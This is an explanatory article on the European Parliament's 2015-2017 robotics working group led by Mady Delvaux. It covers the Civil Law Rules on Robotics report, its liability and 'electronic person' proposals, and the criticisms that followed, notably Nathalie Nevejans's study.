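# Mady Delvaux and the European Parliament working group behind the Civil Law Rules on Robotics report, 2015 to 2017

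## What was the robotics working group, and why did Parliament set it up?

The working group on robotics and artificial intelligence consisted of members of the European Parliament who prepared proposals for European civil law on robots. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, usually called JURI, set it up on 20 January 2015. Its chair, the Luxembourg social democrat Mady Delvaux, wrote the resulting report. The full Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 February 2017 as the resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics. The report is best known for suggesting that the EU study a legal status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots.

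The subject suited JURI because the committee handles civil law, which covers who pays when a machine hurts someone. It also handles company law, intellectual property and ethical questions about new technology.

Delvaux told the robot law researcher Yueh-Hsuan Weng in an interview, "I am not a scientist" (Weng, 2016, *A European perspective on robot law*). She had studied Latin, Greek and French and worked as a teacher until she entered politics in 1989. In Luxembourg she was at various times minister for social security, transport, telecommunication and education. She entered the European Parliament in 2014, less than a year before the working group began, and became a vice-chair of JURI.

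### How Parliament asks for a law

Parliament amends EU laws and votes on them, but as a rule only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose them. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament may use a legislative own-initiative report to ask the Commission to propose a law.

The report starts in a committee, where one member, the rapporteur, writes a draft. Other committees with an interest in the subject send opinions, members table amendments, and the committee votes. The text then needs a majority of all members of Parliament, not just of those who vote, so an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The most the working group could bring about was a request to the Commission. The European Parliament's *Robots*, a press release of January 2017, explained that the Commission need not do what Parliament asks but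 must give its reasons if it refuses.

### Who pays when a robot does damage

The Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a neighbour's window to get at some cleaning supplies. Whom can the neighbour sue?

Under fault liability, the neighbour has to show that someone, perhaps the owner, could have foreseen and prevented what the robot did. Under strict liability, the neighbour only has to prove the damage and its cause. A legal system might apply this rule to robots by classing them as dangerous objects. Product liability is a form of strict liability for manufacturers. Under the 1985 EU directive in force when the group met, the neighbour had to prove the damage, a defect in the robot and the link between the two. The manufacturer could still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific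 and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale.

Robots that learn make all of these rules harder to apply. The harm may come from a mixture of hardware, self-learning software, sensors and unpredictable surroundings, and the victim may be unable to trace it to anyone's conduct. The *Final Report Summary* of RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on robots and the law, makes this point on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. According to the summary, heavier liability might make robots safer and easier for the public to accept, but it might also deter manufacturers and users.

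The neighbour cannot sue the robot, because in law the robot is an object. Only legal subjects have rights and duties and can be parties to a lawsuit. Human beings are subjects from birth. Companies are subjects too, although they have no feelings, because legislatures have found it useful to let them own property, owe debts and answer for them in court. Subjects of this second kind are called legal persons. RoboLaw's researchers found that robots did not have this status in any jurisdiction they studied, but said a legislature could create it. The robots would need to be registered and have some way of owning property, and someone would have to decide who speaks for a robot in court.

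### "Electronic persons" before 2015

Legal scholars had been asking since the 1980s whether intelligent machines might need a legal status, mostly with software in mind. FIDIS, a European research network on identity in the information society, concluded in one report that courts could manage for now by interpreting and stretching existing law, but that "limited legal personhood with strict liability" would probably be a good way, eventually, to make someone answerable for what autonomous systems do. By 2012 roboticists were using the phrase "electronic personhood". Gunther, Loffler and colleagues gave a paper that year at the RO-MAN robotics conference called *Issues of privacy and electronic personhood in robotics*.

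A more detailed scheme followed on 31 December 2012, in a "suggestion for a green paper" on the legal issues from euRobotics, a programme to promote European robotics with money from the EU's research budget. (A green paper opens a public consultation.) The French technology lawyer Alain Bensoussan summarised the scheme in a magazine column, Lexing's *Eurobotics* (2015). Each robot would become an electronic person when it entered a public register, much like the register of companies. Anyone who dealt with the robot could look up its owner, abilities, dangers and assets. To qualify, it would need a minimum of assets, based on its field of action, risks and degree of autonomy, and those assets would pay for any damage. This one entity would combine the liabilities of users, sellers and manufacturers. The text left some large questions open, such as when the personality would begin and end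 and who would keep the register.

Bensoussan reported as an advocate. He had argued for nearly three years for a distinct "robot personality", and he found comparing robots to companies unsatisfactory because a company cannot act without human beings.

### RoboLaw and the workshop of September 2014

RoboLaw, a consortium of lawyers, engineers and philosophers, brought the subject to JURI. It began work in 2012 with a budget of €1.9 million, including €1.4 million from the Commission. It published its guidelines on 22 September 2014 and presented them to the committee two days later, according to an *Economist* article that Siegel (2014) reposted as *Robot jurisprudence*. The researchers had examined driverless cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots separately because they thought such different machines needed different rules.

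Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) held a workshop on upcoming issues in EU law, with robotics as one of five topics. It asked for a paper from Andrea Bertolini and Erica Palmerini, who coordinated the RoboLaw project. Both specialised in private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. In their chapter of the workshop volume, Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014), *Upcoming issues of EU law*, they argued partly for acting quickly. They wrote that robots would arrive whatever Europe did, that countries that moved first would influence how manufacturers built them, and that early choices would be hard to undo.

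They proposed a different approach to liability for almost every type of machine. Insurance could cover driverless cars. For prostheses, they preferred a no-fault compensation fund, because private insurers might avoid a market with so few users. They suggested that the law might grant care robots legal personhood "in some cases".

Bertolini and Palmerini's version worked like a small company. Someone would provide the robot with capital, which would be used to pay for any harm it caused. Any fees the robot earned could be split between a dividend for the owner and a reserve against future damage. The arrangement would shield the people behind the robot, and whoever put up the capital would ultimately bear the loss. Bertolini and Palmerini said explicitly that this did not mean recognising the robot as an autonomous being. They also conceded that insurance could achieve some of the same results,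 which weakens the proposal considerably.

Bertolini explained the reasoning a month later in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014). He argued that a robot that learns and works without supervision is still a product, and that lawyers would have a reason to treat a machine as a bearer of rights only if it chose its own goals. He considered such a machine science fiction, and also undesirable, because people buy robots to do what they are told.

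Delvaux told Weng that she had learned of the RoboLaw project at a workshop in autumn 2014, four months before the group was founded, and that the project's results "laid the cornerstone of our work in the European Parliament". It would have been a shame, she added, not to react to so much effort. Her testimony makes it likely that the RoboLaw results gave the committee its starting material. The Sant'Anna school went further in its notice *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016), claiming that Bertolini's appearance before JURI set off "an intense political debate" that led to the group's creation. That claim rests on the school's own account, in an announcement for a summer school that Bertolini ran. JURI had already picked robotics as a topic before he spoke, so some interest existed before the hearing.

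### The group and its brief

Delvaux wrote in the explanatory statement to her *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) that the working group's main purpose was to draft civil law rules on robotics and AI. It included members of JURI and of the committees on industry, the internal market and employment. In an interview with Delvaux that EuropaWire (2015) carried that April, Parliament announced that every political group had a representative and that the working group planned to work for at least a year.

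Delvaux gave no names in her statement. The procedure file on Parltrack, a site that tracks Parliament's business, lists the shadow rapporteurs, the JURI members who followed the report for the other political groups: Therese Comodini Cachia for the centre-right European People's Party, Angel Dzhambazki for the Conservatives and Reformists, Jean-Marie Cavada for the Liberals, Max Andersson for the Greens and Laura Ferrara for the Eurosceptic EFDD group. They may well have sat in the working group, but shadow rapporteurs did not have to.

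On its page *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, the European Parliament described the group's mission as giving members information, putting them in touch with academic experts and gathering material for later legislation. The page lists meetings on 3 March, 16 June and 27 September 2016. Delvaux's draft is dated 31 May 2016, so the last two meetings took place after she had written it, while other committees were still preparing their opinions.

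The April 2015 interview is the best evidence of what Delvaux initially thought the group was for. She wanted it to cover every kind of robot, from industrial arms and vacuum cleaners to surgical robots, drones and cars, one type at a time. "Androids are our last concern," she said. The existing EU directive on machinery covered things like speed but not a machine's intelligence. She thought Europe needed common technical standards and answers on liability, personal data and hacking. She also thought that if robots really made life easier, everyone should be able to afford them.

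Much of her case was economic. She argued that the United States, China, Korea and Japan had ambitious programmes, and that without its own legal framework Europe would see its market "invaded by robots from outside". She expected automation to destroy some jobs and create others, and thought it might bring some factories back to Europe. A legal status for robots does not come up in the interview. Even in July 2016, when the draft was already public, she described it to Weng as an option for "a second step", after rules for self-driving cars and drones.

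### The hearing of 21 April 2016

JURI held a public hearing with outside experts nearly six weeks before the date on Delvaux's draft. EU Reporter published Parliament's account of the hearing in *#Robots*, with a sentence or two from each speaker.

Pawel Kwiatkowski, of the Warsaw law firm Gessel, raised the question of whether a robot can express an intention. This matters for contracts because they depend on what the parties intend, and civil law does not recognise robots. He thought the answer was very simple for simple algorithms, but told the members "I think we have a problem" with more complex ones.

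Bertolini returned, this time to speak about liability models and risk management, according to his summer school's notice, *Dr. Bertolini's presentation on the Regulation of Robotics at the JURI Committee* (2016). Parliament's account includes nothing from him on either subject and quotes only his call for a European robotics agency, which would set technical standards for manufacturers and so help turn European research into a European industry.

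The other two experts looked further ahead. Olle Häggström, a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, warned that "these things might happen sooner than we think", though it is unclear from the account what he meant by "these things". Niel Bowerman of Oxford University argued that some advances in AI could be destabilising and that some nations might adapt badly. He wanted the EU to consider the whole world and to set frameworks that favoured stability and wellbeing. Delvaux kept her own remarks that day to drones and self-driving cars, for which she said she had immediate proposals. However, her draft includes a warning that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and test humanity's ability to control it. Häggström and Bowerman may have influenced this warning, but she credited nobody for it.

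She was no more specific about the rest of the advice, writing only that the group had consulted experts "from very diverse backgrounds" and that their contributions were in the text. Readers can check only RoboLaw's contribution, because its wording survives. According to the project's final summary on CORDIS, robots cannot be liable themselves, but their makers, owners or users may be if they could have foreseen and avoided the harm, and strict liability may apply if the robot counts as a dangerous object. Delvaux made the same points in the same order, often in the same words. Her paragraph on training for surgeons is nearly as close to the 2014 Pisa chapter and shares its phrase "highest degree of professional competence".

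Delvaux's method differed from RoboLaw's. Bertolini had written that looking for a single definition of "robot" served no purpose, and that a machine's ability to learn or act alone was not in itself a reason to change the law. Delvaux asked the Commission for a common European definition of "smart autonomous robots", and she based her argument for a new legal status on their autonomy.

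## What did Delvaux's draft report of May 2016 propose?

Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, asked the Commission to propose a directive, a type of EU law that each member state puts into effect through its own legislation. Her 22-page draft, dated 31 May, has lettered recitals that give the reasons, followed by 38 numbered paragraphs of opinions and requests and an annex on what the directive should contain. She wanted the directive to cover developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, and she wanted the Commission to update the law if much more autonomous robots became possible (paragraph 25).

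### Why existing law might fail

Delvaux set out her reasoning on liability in recitals Q to Z. She defined autonomy as a robot's ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control (recital R). She described this autonomy as "of a purely technological nature", so a robot could have it without having a mind.

Delvaux argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it is a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner or user (S). Like RoboLaw, she accepted that existing rules work when someone could have foreseen and avoided the harm (U). But a robot that learns from its own experience may do things that nobody foresaw (Z), so the rules may not determine who must pay (V). She thought the 1985 product liability directive would not help much, because it covered only manufacturing defects (Y). She saw a similar problem with contracts when machines choose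 whom to deal with, negotiate the terms and decide whether to carry them out (X).

Delvaux concluded that Europe needed rules on how a machine could itself be responsible, "partly or entirely", for its actions, and that the question of robots' legal status was becoming more urgent (S). Robots might count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or they might need a new category (T).

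This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. If victims cannot find out who was at fault, a legislature can decide who pays while still treating the robot as an object. In her undated article *Standardising the Rights of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Delvaux conceded that as robots become more autonomous, it gets harder to connect a user's command with the robot's behaviour, "but this connection always exists". If she was right, the main problem for victims is proof, which strict liability would ease.

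### Who would pay

Delvaux's main remedy was strict liability (paragraph 27). Paragraph 26 would stop the law from reducing compensation just because a machine had caused the harm, except in cases of property damage. Neither paragraph specifies who would be strictly liable, but in recital P she suggested starting with whoever was best placed to insure.

Paragraph 28 proposed dividing liability among the responsible parties according to the instructions the robot had received and its autonomy. Other parties would owe less if the robot had a greater ability to learn or act alone, and a "teacher" would owe more the longer they had spent on the robot's "education". Delvaux wanted courts to distinguish between skills a robot had learned from a teacher and skills it had picked up by itself.

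Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, thought it made sense to divide responsibility between an owner and a manufacturer. But he warned in his piece for the Oxford Martin School that working out which instructions had contributed to an action might be "a superhuman task", even if the robot could print out all its reasoning.

To make payment more certain, Delvaux suggested compulsory insurance (29) and a fund for damage that no insurance covered (30). The producer would insure the robot, whereas car insurance covers what human drivers do. Sandberg thought this might work but left much of the problem to insurers, who already worried that self-driving cars could produce many related claims at once.

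### The six options in paragraph 31

Delvaux also asked the Commission to "explore the implications of all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of the future law. She gave six examples:

- **(a)** Producers or owners would have to buy insurance, as car owners do.
- **(b)** A compensation fund would pay for uninsured damage. It could also take in investments, donations and the fees that robots earned for their services.
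- **(c)** The manufacturer, programmer, owner and user could have limited liability if the robot had a fund, to which they could all contribute. Victims of property damage could claim only up to the fund's limit. Other kinds of damage would have no such limit.
- **(d)** The Commission would consider whether to have one fund for all smart autonomous robots or one for each category, and whether people should pay in once or periodically.
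- **(e)** A registration number would link each robot to its fund in an EU register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the fund's limits and contributors.
- **(f)** "At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could have the status of electronic persons, with specific rights and obligations. They would have to make good any damage they caused. The status would apply when robots made "smart autonomous decisions" or dealt independently with third parties.

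Much of this resembles earlier proposals from euRobotics and from Bertolini and Palmerini, which included a public register and robots with their own capital.

In paragraph 31(f), Delvaux asked the Commission only to study the idea of electronic persons. The annex is further evidence that the request was tentative, because it recommends that the directive include strict liability, compulsory insurance and a fund, but does not mention them. Delvaux named one obligation for electronic persons, to pay for damage, and no rights.

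### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a self-learning delivery robot takes a shortcut through a shop, destroys €50,000 worth of goods and injures a passer-by, whose losses come to €40,000. The robot's fund holds €30,000, which is also its limit.

Under 31(c), the shopkeeper can claim €30,000 and has to bear the other €20,000, however rich the manufacturer is. The passer-by can claim the full €40,000, but if the shopkeeper's claim has already emptied the fund, that money has to come from an insurer or the people responsible for the robot. Delvaux did not specify which claim would come first, or whether both would draw on the same fund.

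Paragraph 28 could also leave the passer-by only partly compensated. It contains no formula, but suppose a court attributes 30% of the robot's behaviour to the manufacturer's instructions, 20% to the owner's training and 50% to what the robot learned by itself. Of the €40,000 in damage, the manufacturer would then owe €12,000 and the owner €8,000, and nobody would owe the remaining €20,000. The uncompensated amount would be larger with a more autonomous robot, so a manufacturer could reduce its own share by making its robots more autonomous.

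Sandberg noticed this problem too. He wrote that if his cleaning robot discovered by itself that it could break windows to reach things, "we humans may be off the hook". He found nothing in the draft that dealt with this.

The robot's €20,000 share could be covered in several ways. The manufacturer could be strictly liable for the whole €40,000, which is a natural way to apply paragraph 27 but hard to reconcile with paragraph 28. The compulsory insurance could cover the robot's share as well as the humans' shares. Or the robot could be an electronic person and owe its share itself.

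The last solution works only if the robot has money. In Pinsent Masons' *EU laws should recognise liability of robots, says MEP*, technology lawyer Stephan Appt said that anyone suing a self-driving car would need "an underlying pot of money". He expected manufacturers to provide it, probably by selling the cars with insurance. Electronic personality would then give the passer-by someone to sue, but much the same companies would pay.

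### Definition, register and agency

The common European definition of "smart autonomous robots" would settle which machines the rules covered (paragraph 1). A robot would qualify if it had a physical body, gained its autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, and adapted its behaviour to its environment. It would not need to be able to learn. This definition leaves out software without a body, even though a program could easily do the negotiating that worried Delvaux in recital X. Sandberg objected that software is what makes robots autonomous, and that it may run in the cloud or in a remote jurisdiction.

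Advanced robots would go into an EU-wide register (2), which a new European agency for robotics and AI would manage. The agency would advise public authorities, recommend regulation where necessary and report to Parliament every year (8 and 9). Delvaux told Weng that she wanted it to employ lawyers and philosophers as well as engineers, and that it could represent Europe in negotiations on international standards. She asked for it to have "a proper budget", yet in paragraph 37 she wrote that the requested proposal would have no financial implications.

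Other paragraphs cover particular uses of robots. Delvaux thought self-driving cars needed rules most urgently (15). She wanted common criteria for choosing places to test robots in real conditions (14) and warned that replacing human carers with robots could dehumanise care (16).

### The Charter on Robotics

The annex also includes a Charter on Robotics, with a voluntary code for engineers, a code for research ethics committees and model licences for designers and users. Under its principles, which come largely from medical ethics, robots should act in people's best interests, not harm them and leave them free to decide how they deal with robots.

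Under the draft report, engineers should aim for reversibility, meaning that a robot has information about which of its actions it can undo and how, so that a user can return to an earlier, safe stage of the work. Designers should build in kill switches, make it possible to reconstruct the steps behind a robot's decisions, and make sure that people can tell a robot is a robot. Users may not turn a robot into a weapon, and should respect privacy, for example by switching off video monitors during intimate procedures.

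Only one of the thirteen points in the designers' licence concerns kill switches, but they appeared in the headline of a news report on the committee's vote the following January, *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017).

### Jobs, basic income and human control

Delvaux worried that robots might take over much of the work people do and so weaken social security systems, which depend on contributions from wages. In paragraph 23 she suggested considering "the possible need" for companies to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, for the purposes of tax and social security. In the annex she was much firmer, writing that companies "should be obliged" to disclose how many smart robots they use, how much they save in social security contributions by using robots in place of staff, and how much of their revenue comes from robots and AI. She also invited member states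 to seriously consider a general basic income.

In recital I, Delvaux warned of a much more distant possibility, that AI might surpass human intellect. If people did not prepare, she wrote, even "the survival of the species" might be at stake. She proposed nothing about this in the 38 paragraphs. The closest provision in the annex is in the engineers' code, which calls reversibility a necessary condition of controllability, but reversibility there means undoing a robot's last few actions.

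### How Delvaux explained the draft

In interviews, Delvaux made electronic personality sound less urgent than recital S did. The "second step" she described to Weng in July 2016 was a possible answer to whether owners should still be liable when their smart robots make their own decisions. She was thinking of robots with more advanced AI that could teach themselves. In January 2017, on the day of the committee's vote, she said in EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots* that robots might get a limited "e-personality", at least for compensation. She compared it to the status of companies but said it was "not for tomorrow".

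The draft does not clearly follow this order. Paragraph 25 separates the robots of the next 10 to 15 years from more autonomous ones that might come later, but paragraph 31(f) is part of the assessment of the first law, alongside ordinary insurance. Someone reading only the draft could reasonably have thought that Delvaux wanted an answer on electronic persons soon.

Her comparison with companies could also be read in different ways. According to Nextgov's *The EU Is Exploring Legal Personhood for Robots* (2017), the purpose was to hold companies accountable for the machines they made. But company status also protects the people behind a company from some of its debts, and 31(c) would give a robot's manufacturer similar protection against claims for property damage.

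Delvaux told EU Reporter that, in the meantime, there were two ways to decide who pays. One was to hold the manufacturer strictly liable, as the party best placed to limit the damage. The other was to test the robot beforehand to assess its risks and have everyone involved share the cost of compensation. The May draft contains nothing like the second option.

In *The Robot Economy*, an interview Robohub published in October 2016, Delvaux said of robots' effect on jobs that "no one really knows what the impact will be." She wanted the Commission to track which jobs robots took over. If robots did destroy jobs, she suggested, a tax on them might help pay for a basic income. "Industry is alarmed, but we should at least think about this," she said. The draft itself does not propose a robot tax, although the company disclosures would make one easier to collect.

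By January she called employment the biggest challenge for society and education, but she expected some low-skilled jobs to survive and robots to work alongside people. She welcomed the use of robots for heavy or dangerous tasks. In the French version of the interview, the European Parliament's *Mady Delvaux : « Un cadre légal en matière de robotique est nécessaire »* (2017), she acknowledged that the passage on basic income was controversial.

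Delvaux also said in October that she had known nothing about robots when she began, and that the work had changed her from a mild sceptic into someone friendlier to the technology. She said she disliked science fiction, yet her draft begins with Frankenstein's monster and then discusses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Sandberg called the reference to Asimov and self-aware robots a "rhetorical blunder" because it encouraged journalists to misread the text.

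### First reactions

The German engineering association VDMA, which represents companies such as Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, objected within weeks. Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran its robotics and automation department, said that a legal framework with electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as 'Electronic Persons' in Europe* (2016). He expected such a framework to be very bureaucratic and to stunt the development of robotics. Like Delvaux, though, he accepted that self-driving cars would soon need a legal framework.

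Schwarzkopf also disputed the link between robots and unemployment. He said that between 2010 and 2015, the German car industry increased its industrial robots by 17% and its employees by 13%. These figures show that both can grow together in an expanding industry, but not how many people the carmakers would have hired without the robots.

In September the news service Science|Business gathered more objections in *Treating robots like electronic people is a bad idea* (2016). Susanne Bieller of the trade association EUnited Robotics said that the draft addressed "problems that don't exist yet" and that it likened today's robots to Frankenstein's monster. Her second complaint is unfair, since Delvaux mentioned the monster only as an example of what people had long imagined. Geoff Pegman, who ran a British robotics company, thought rules for such different machines would run into problems of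 definition. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian member of Parliament's industry committee, opposed a new agency. She liked the idea of a code of conduct but wanted industry to write it.

The International Federation of Robotics' *IFR statement on the proposed EU-wide rules on robotics*, from February 2017, took a similar position on the version the committee had by then approved. The federation supported an ethics code written together with industry and opposed a register, an agency and a robot tax. Its secretariat was based at the VDMA in Frankfurt, so the statement was hardly an independent second opinion.

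Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, was much more positive about most of the text. In *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, Winfield (2017) regretted that most news coverage of the January vote had focused on personhood. He praised the ethics code, the requirement for risk assessments in applications for research funding, and the tools for tracing a robot's decisions. He also supported the proposed agency, which industry opposed. He argued that people trust airliners partly because regulators certify them and investigators study every accident, and that robots needed something similar.

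Winfield described personhood as "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist". He understood why Delvaux had raised it in connection with liability, but noted that her own code for engineers treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". That is hard to reconcile with recital S, where she called for rules on how a machine could be responsible. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected to the word "person", suggesting in IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry* that anyone who puts it in such a draft is probably in trouble. Nathalie Nevejans had already rejected legal personality for robots in an October 2016 study for the European Parliament.

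## What did the commissioned studies say about the draft?

The Legal Affairs Committee commissioned a review of Delvaux's draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in northern France. Her 29-page study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), commented on the draft's legal and ethical proposals. She worked from legislation, court rulings and earlier writing on robots, and collected no new data. She referred readers to her own treatise on robot law, which had not yet been published, for fuller versions of several arguments. Parliament published the study with a notice that the opinions were hers.

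A catalogue entry dates Nevejans's study to 12 October 2016. Five days later, JURI held a workshop on robotics with members of national parliaments. The draft programme, the European Parliament's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), set aside 45 minutes for Delvaux's report and scheduled Nevejans's comments right after Delvaux's presentation. The other speakers included the AI researchers Francesca Rossi of IBM and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. JURI did not vote on the report until January, so its members had three months to consider the study.

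### What Nevejans supported

Nevejans thought it was time to legislate, even though robots were not yet common. In her view, most areas of law needed only small adjustments. Copyright law, for instance, might need a rule on works that a robot creates. Civil liability worried her more, because a machine might cause damage that nobody could trace to a human error. She liked Delvaux's plan for a law covering the next 10 to 15 years, with updates later, since one discovery, such as a tiny, long-lasting power source for nanorobots, could change the field.

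Nevejans also wanted a common European definition of smart autonomous robots, but a more precise one. Delvaux's draft had paragraphs on surgical robots and drones, but surgeons operate the Da Vinci robot by remote control and people on the ground fly most drones, so neither easily counts as a smart autonomous robot. Nevejans would also have cut "or influence" from the definition of autonomy as independence from "external control or influence". An autonomous robot is influenced from outside because it makes its decisions in response to what its sensors pick up.

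Nevejans called strict liability "very interesting" and fully supported the principle that victims should not receive less because a robot caused the harm. But she began her quotation from paragraph 26 just after the words that exclude damage to property. She also recommended the options in paragraph 31(a) to (e), insurance and perhaps a fund, as better at compensating victims than electronic persons. One of them, 31(c), caps claims for damaged property, so the shopkeeper in the earlier delivery robot example would lose €20,000.

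She thought the 1985 product liability directive covered more than Delvaux believed. Producers who failed to warn customers of a robot's dangers might be liable under it, and courts might attribute some of the damage caused by learning robots to a defect. For cases outside the directive, she suggested that the programmer should pay for a harmful application on an open-source robot, the designer or producer for a faulty algorithm, and the user or owner for damage during use or training.

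Nevejans's most useful suggestion is a liability rule for hired robots. If several shops in turn have hired and taught the same robot, it may be impossible to tell whose teaching caused the damage. The hire company should then pay unless the evidence points to someone else. This gives the victim someone to sue even when the cause is unknown, the situation that troubled Delvaux in recital V. Nevejans applied the rule only to hired robots, but a legislature could extend it to others.

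### The case against electronic persons

Nevejans considered legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She discussed two reasons for treating something as a person in law. One is that it resembles human beings. People who want legal personality for animals, for example, point out that animals can suffer. Delvaux could not rely on this reason because she had not claimed that robots were conscious. The other reason is practical, and it is why companies are legal persons. But Nevejans wrote that a company is "a mere empty shell" without human beings, since it can act only when they act for it.

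She then asked who would act for a robot. If a human did, she argued, the electronic person would be an elaborate fiction with no purpose. If nobody did, the law would be making a legal actor out of a machine with no consciousness, feelings or will of its own. She suspected that Delvaux intended the second arrangement, because recital S calls for rules on how a machine can be responsible for what it does.

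A legal person can be useful even though human beings are behind it. Every company has people behind it, and its legal status keeps its money apart from its owners' money, so shareholders usually lose no more than they invested. That status also lets a supplier sue one company instead of a thousand shareholders. The robot with its own capital that Bertolini and Palmerini had proposed to JURI in 2014 would have worked in much the same way. Nevejans did not consider these effects, so her argument does not rule out their proposal.

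Her argument was stronger for robots with no person acting for them. Someone has to receive the court papers, hire a lawyer and decide whether to settle, and no robot in 2016 could do these things. The lack of a will does not by itself rule out legal personality, since a newborn baby can own a house and have a guardian manage it. But a robot would also need someone like a guardian, and Delvaux did not specify who that would be.

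Nevejans's best argument was that insurance, perhaps with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively than making robots electronic persons. She gave no figures, but the delivery robot example shows why she was probably right. The robot did €90,000 of damage and had €30,000. Making it a person would add no money, whereas an insurance policy with a limit of €100,000 could pay both victims in full. Ordinary liability insurance pays nothing if nobody is liable, so the law would still have to specify whose liability the policy covers, which it could do by making the producer or owner strictly liable. Anyone who favours electronic personhood therefore has to explain what it would do for victims that strict liability and compulsory insurance could not, and Delvaux's draft does not explain this.

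Nevejans's argument about rights is much weaker, because legislatures choose which rights a legal person has. Companies can own property and sue, but they cannot marry or vote. Nevejans asked whether robots would have rights to life, dignity, equality and retirement. She imagined a robot refusing to cross dangerous ground, a farm robot demanding leave and a care robot asking for a salary before it looked after an elderly person. She argued that nobody would want to buy such machines, so the rights could destroy the market. She cited paragraph 31(b), under which fees for a robot's services could go into the compensation fund, as evidence that Delvaux was considering a right to be paid. She had just recommended the same paragraph as an alternative to personality. However, Delvaux did invite the question by writing of "specific rights" without naming any.

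Nevejans also worried about the effect of the word "person" outside the courts, where she thought it might revive old fears of artificial beings and reduce humans to the level of machines. Lawyers have long called companies persons without mistaking them for human beings, but the confusion she feared is at least more likely with robots, because some have faces and voices.

### Misleading words and separate rules

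Nevejans recommended the term "autonomous robot" instead of "smart robot". Engineers use "smart robot" for fairly modest machines. Under a 2012 technical standard she cited, an industrial robot counts as smart if it uses a camera to pick up an object and put it in place. She worried that other people would take "smart" to mean a thinking, almost human machine, and that some would be frightened and buyers would be disappointed.

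She attributed this fear to culture, saying that Europeans had grown up with stories of the Golem and other creations that escape human control, while Japan had the friendly cartoon robot Astro Boy. She cited no surveys of what Europeans or Japanese people thought, so this part of the study is guesswork, but her advice about the word is sensible without it.

Like Sandberg, Nevejans objected to the draft's use of Asimov's laws, which recital L applies to designers, producers and operators until robots become self-aware. She pointed out that Asimov wrote the laws for the robots in his stories, not as legal principles for human beings, and made them vague so that the plots would be more interesting.

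She was also unhappy that Delvaux mentioned self-aware robots so calmly. She wrote that conscious robots might outcompete humanity or even destroy it, and she wanted strict regulation of any research that might produce them. She suggested that the proposed European agency identify dangerous fields of research, such as self-replicating nanorobots. Her position seems inconsistent with her complaint that supporters of electronic persons took their ideas from science fiction, and it goes further than anything in Delvaux's 38 paragraphs.

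Nevejans wanted to ban the phrase "robots' liability", which Delvaux used in paragraph 26, because it implies that the robot itself is liable. Her replacement, in the English translation of the study, was "vicarious liability for the robot(s)", which is not much better. Vicarious liability usually means that an employer pays for an employee's wrong, so the phrase still suggests that the robot has done something wrong. She also insisted that only a "physical person" should be liable. Taken literally, this would exempt the companies that make robots, but she cannot have meant that, since she wanted producers to pay.

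Her objection to separate liability rules for smart autonomous robots was more practical. If simpler robots had different rules, each side in a lawsuit would argue for the rules that suited it. The court might need an expert to establish what the robot could do before it knew which rules applied, which would make cases slower and more expensive. Nevejans suggested applying the new rules to all robots, which would avoid this problem but make the common definition she had supported much less important. She also thought paragraph 28 needed simplifying, because judges who knew little about technology might struggle to divide liability according to a robot's instructions, autonomy and education.

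### Her ethical principles and the Charter

Nevejans proposed nine ethical principles of her own, several of them based on European human rights law, above all on human dignity. Under these principles, robots should not harm people, restrict their freedom, invade their privacy, misuse their data, manipulate them or cut them off from others. People should be able to refuse care from a robot and should have equal access to robots. The ninth principle would restrict technologies that give people more than normal human abilities, but not prostheses that restore lost ones.

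Some of these principles are more concrete than Delvaux's. An elderly woman could refuse to let a robot feed her, even if it was perfectly safe, because she found its presence unbearable. Even if her son bought the robot, it could not collect her data without her own consent. Nevejans also turned Delvaux's warning about dehumanised care into a rule that robots may not replace people entirely.

The principle on freedom is harder to apply. Nevejans thought a robot should warn people about danger but then obey them, unless someone else was at risk. A robot could tell an alcoholic not to drink but could not take the bottle away. She also mentioned a robot that stops a child from running away from home. Under her rule, the robot would have to give a warning suited to the child's age and then, it seems, let the child go. She acknowledged that she lacked room to argue the point fully.

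Nevejans was more sceptical about the legal force of the Charter. Codes of conduct normally come from the profession or industry that will follow them, but this one came from Parliament. It was voluntary, so in most cases the worst penalty for breaking it would be exclusion by other members of the profession. The licences were no stronger unless they were written into a contract. For example, a buyer who had never agreed to Delvaux's licence for users would not be bound by its ban on turning a robot into a weapon. She also thought that combining codes and licences of different legal force in one charter would make them all harder to interpret.

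### The open letter of April 2018

Nevejans returned to the issue of electronic persons in 2018, a year after Parliament adopted the resolution. The Commission was preparing its first AI strategy, and she feared that the strategy might include legal personality for robots. In a call for signatures in *AI and Robotics*, Nevejans (2018) said she had written an open letter to the Commission "to fight against this drift". RENFORCE Blog (2018) dates the letter to March.

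By 13 April more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed, according to Euronews (2018). *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, a news report by Hansens, gave the exact number as 162. The number had reached 220 by the time UP Magazine printed the text in *Is there any legal liability for robots?*

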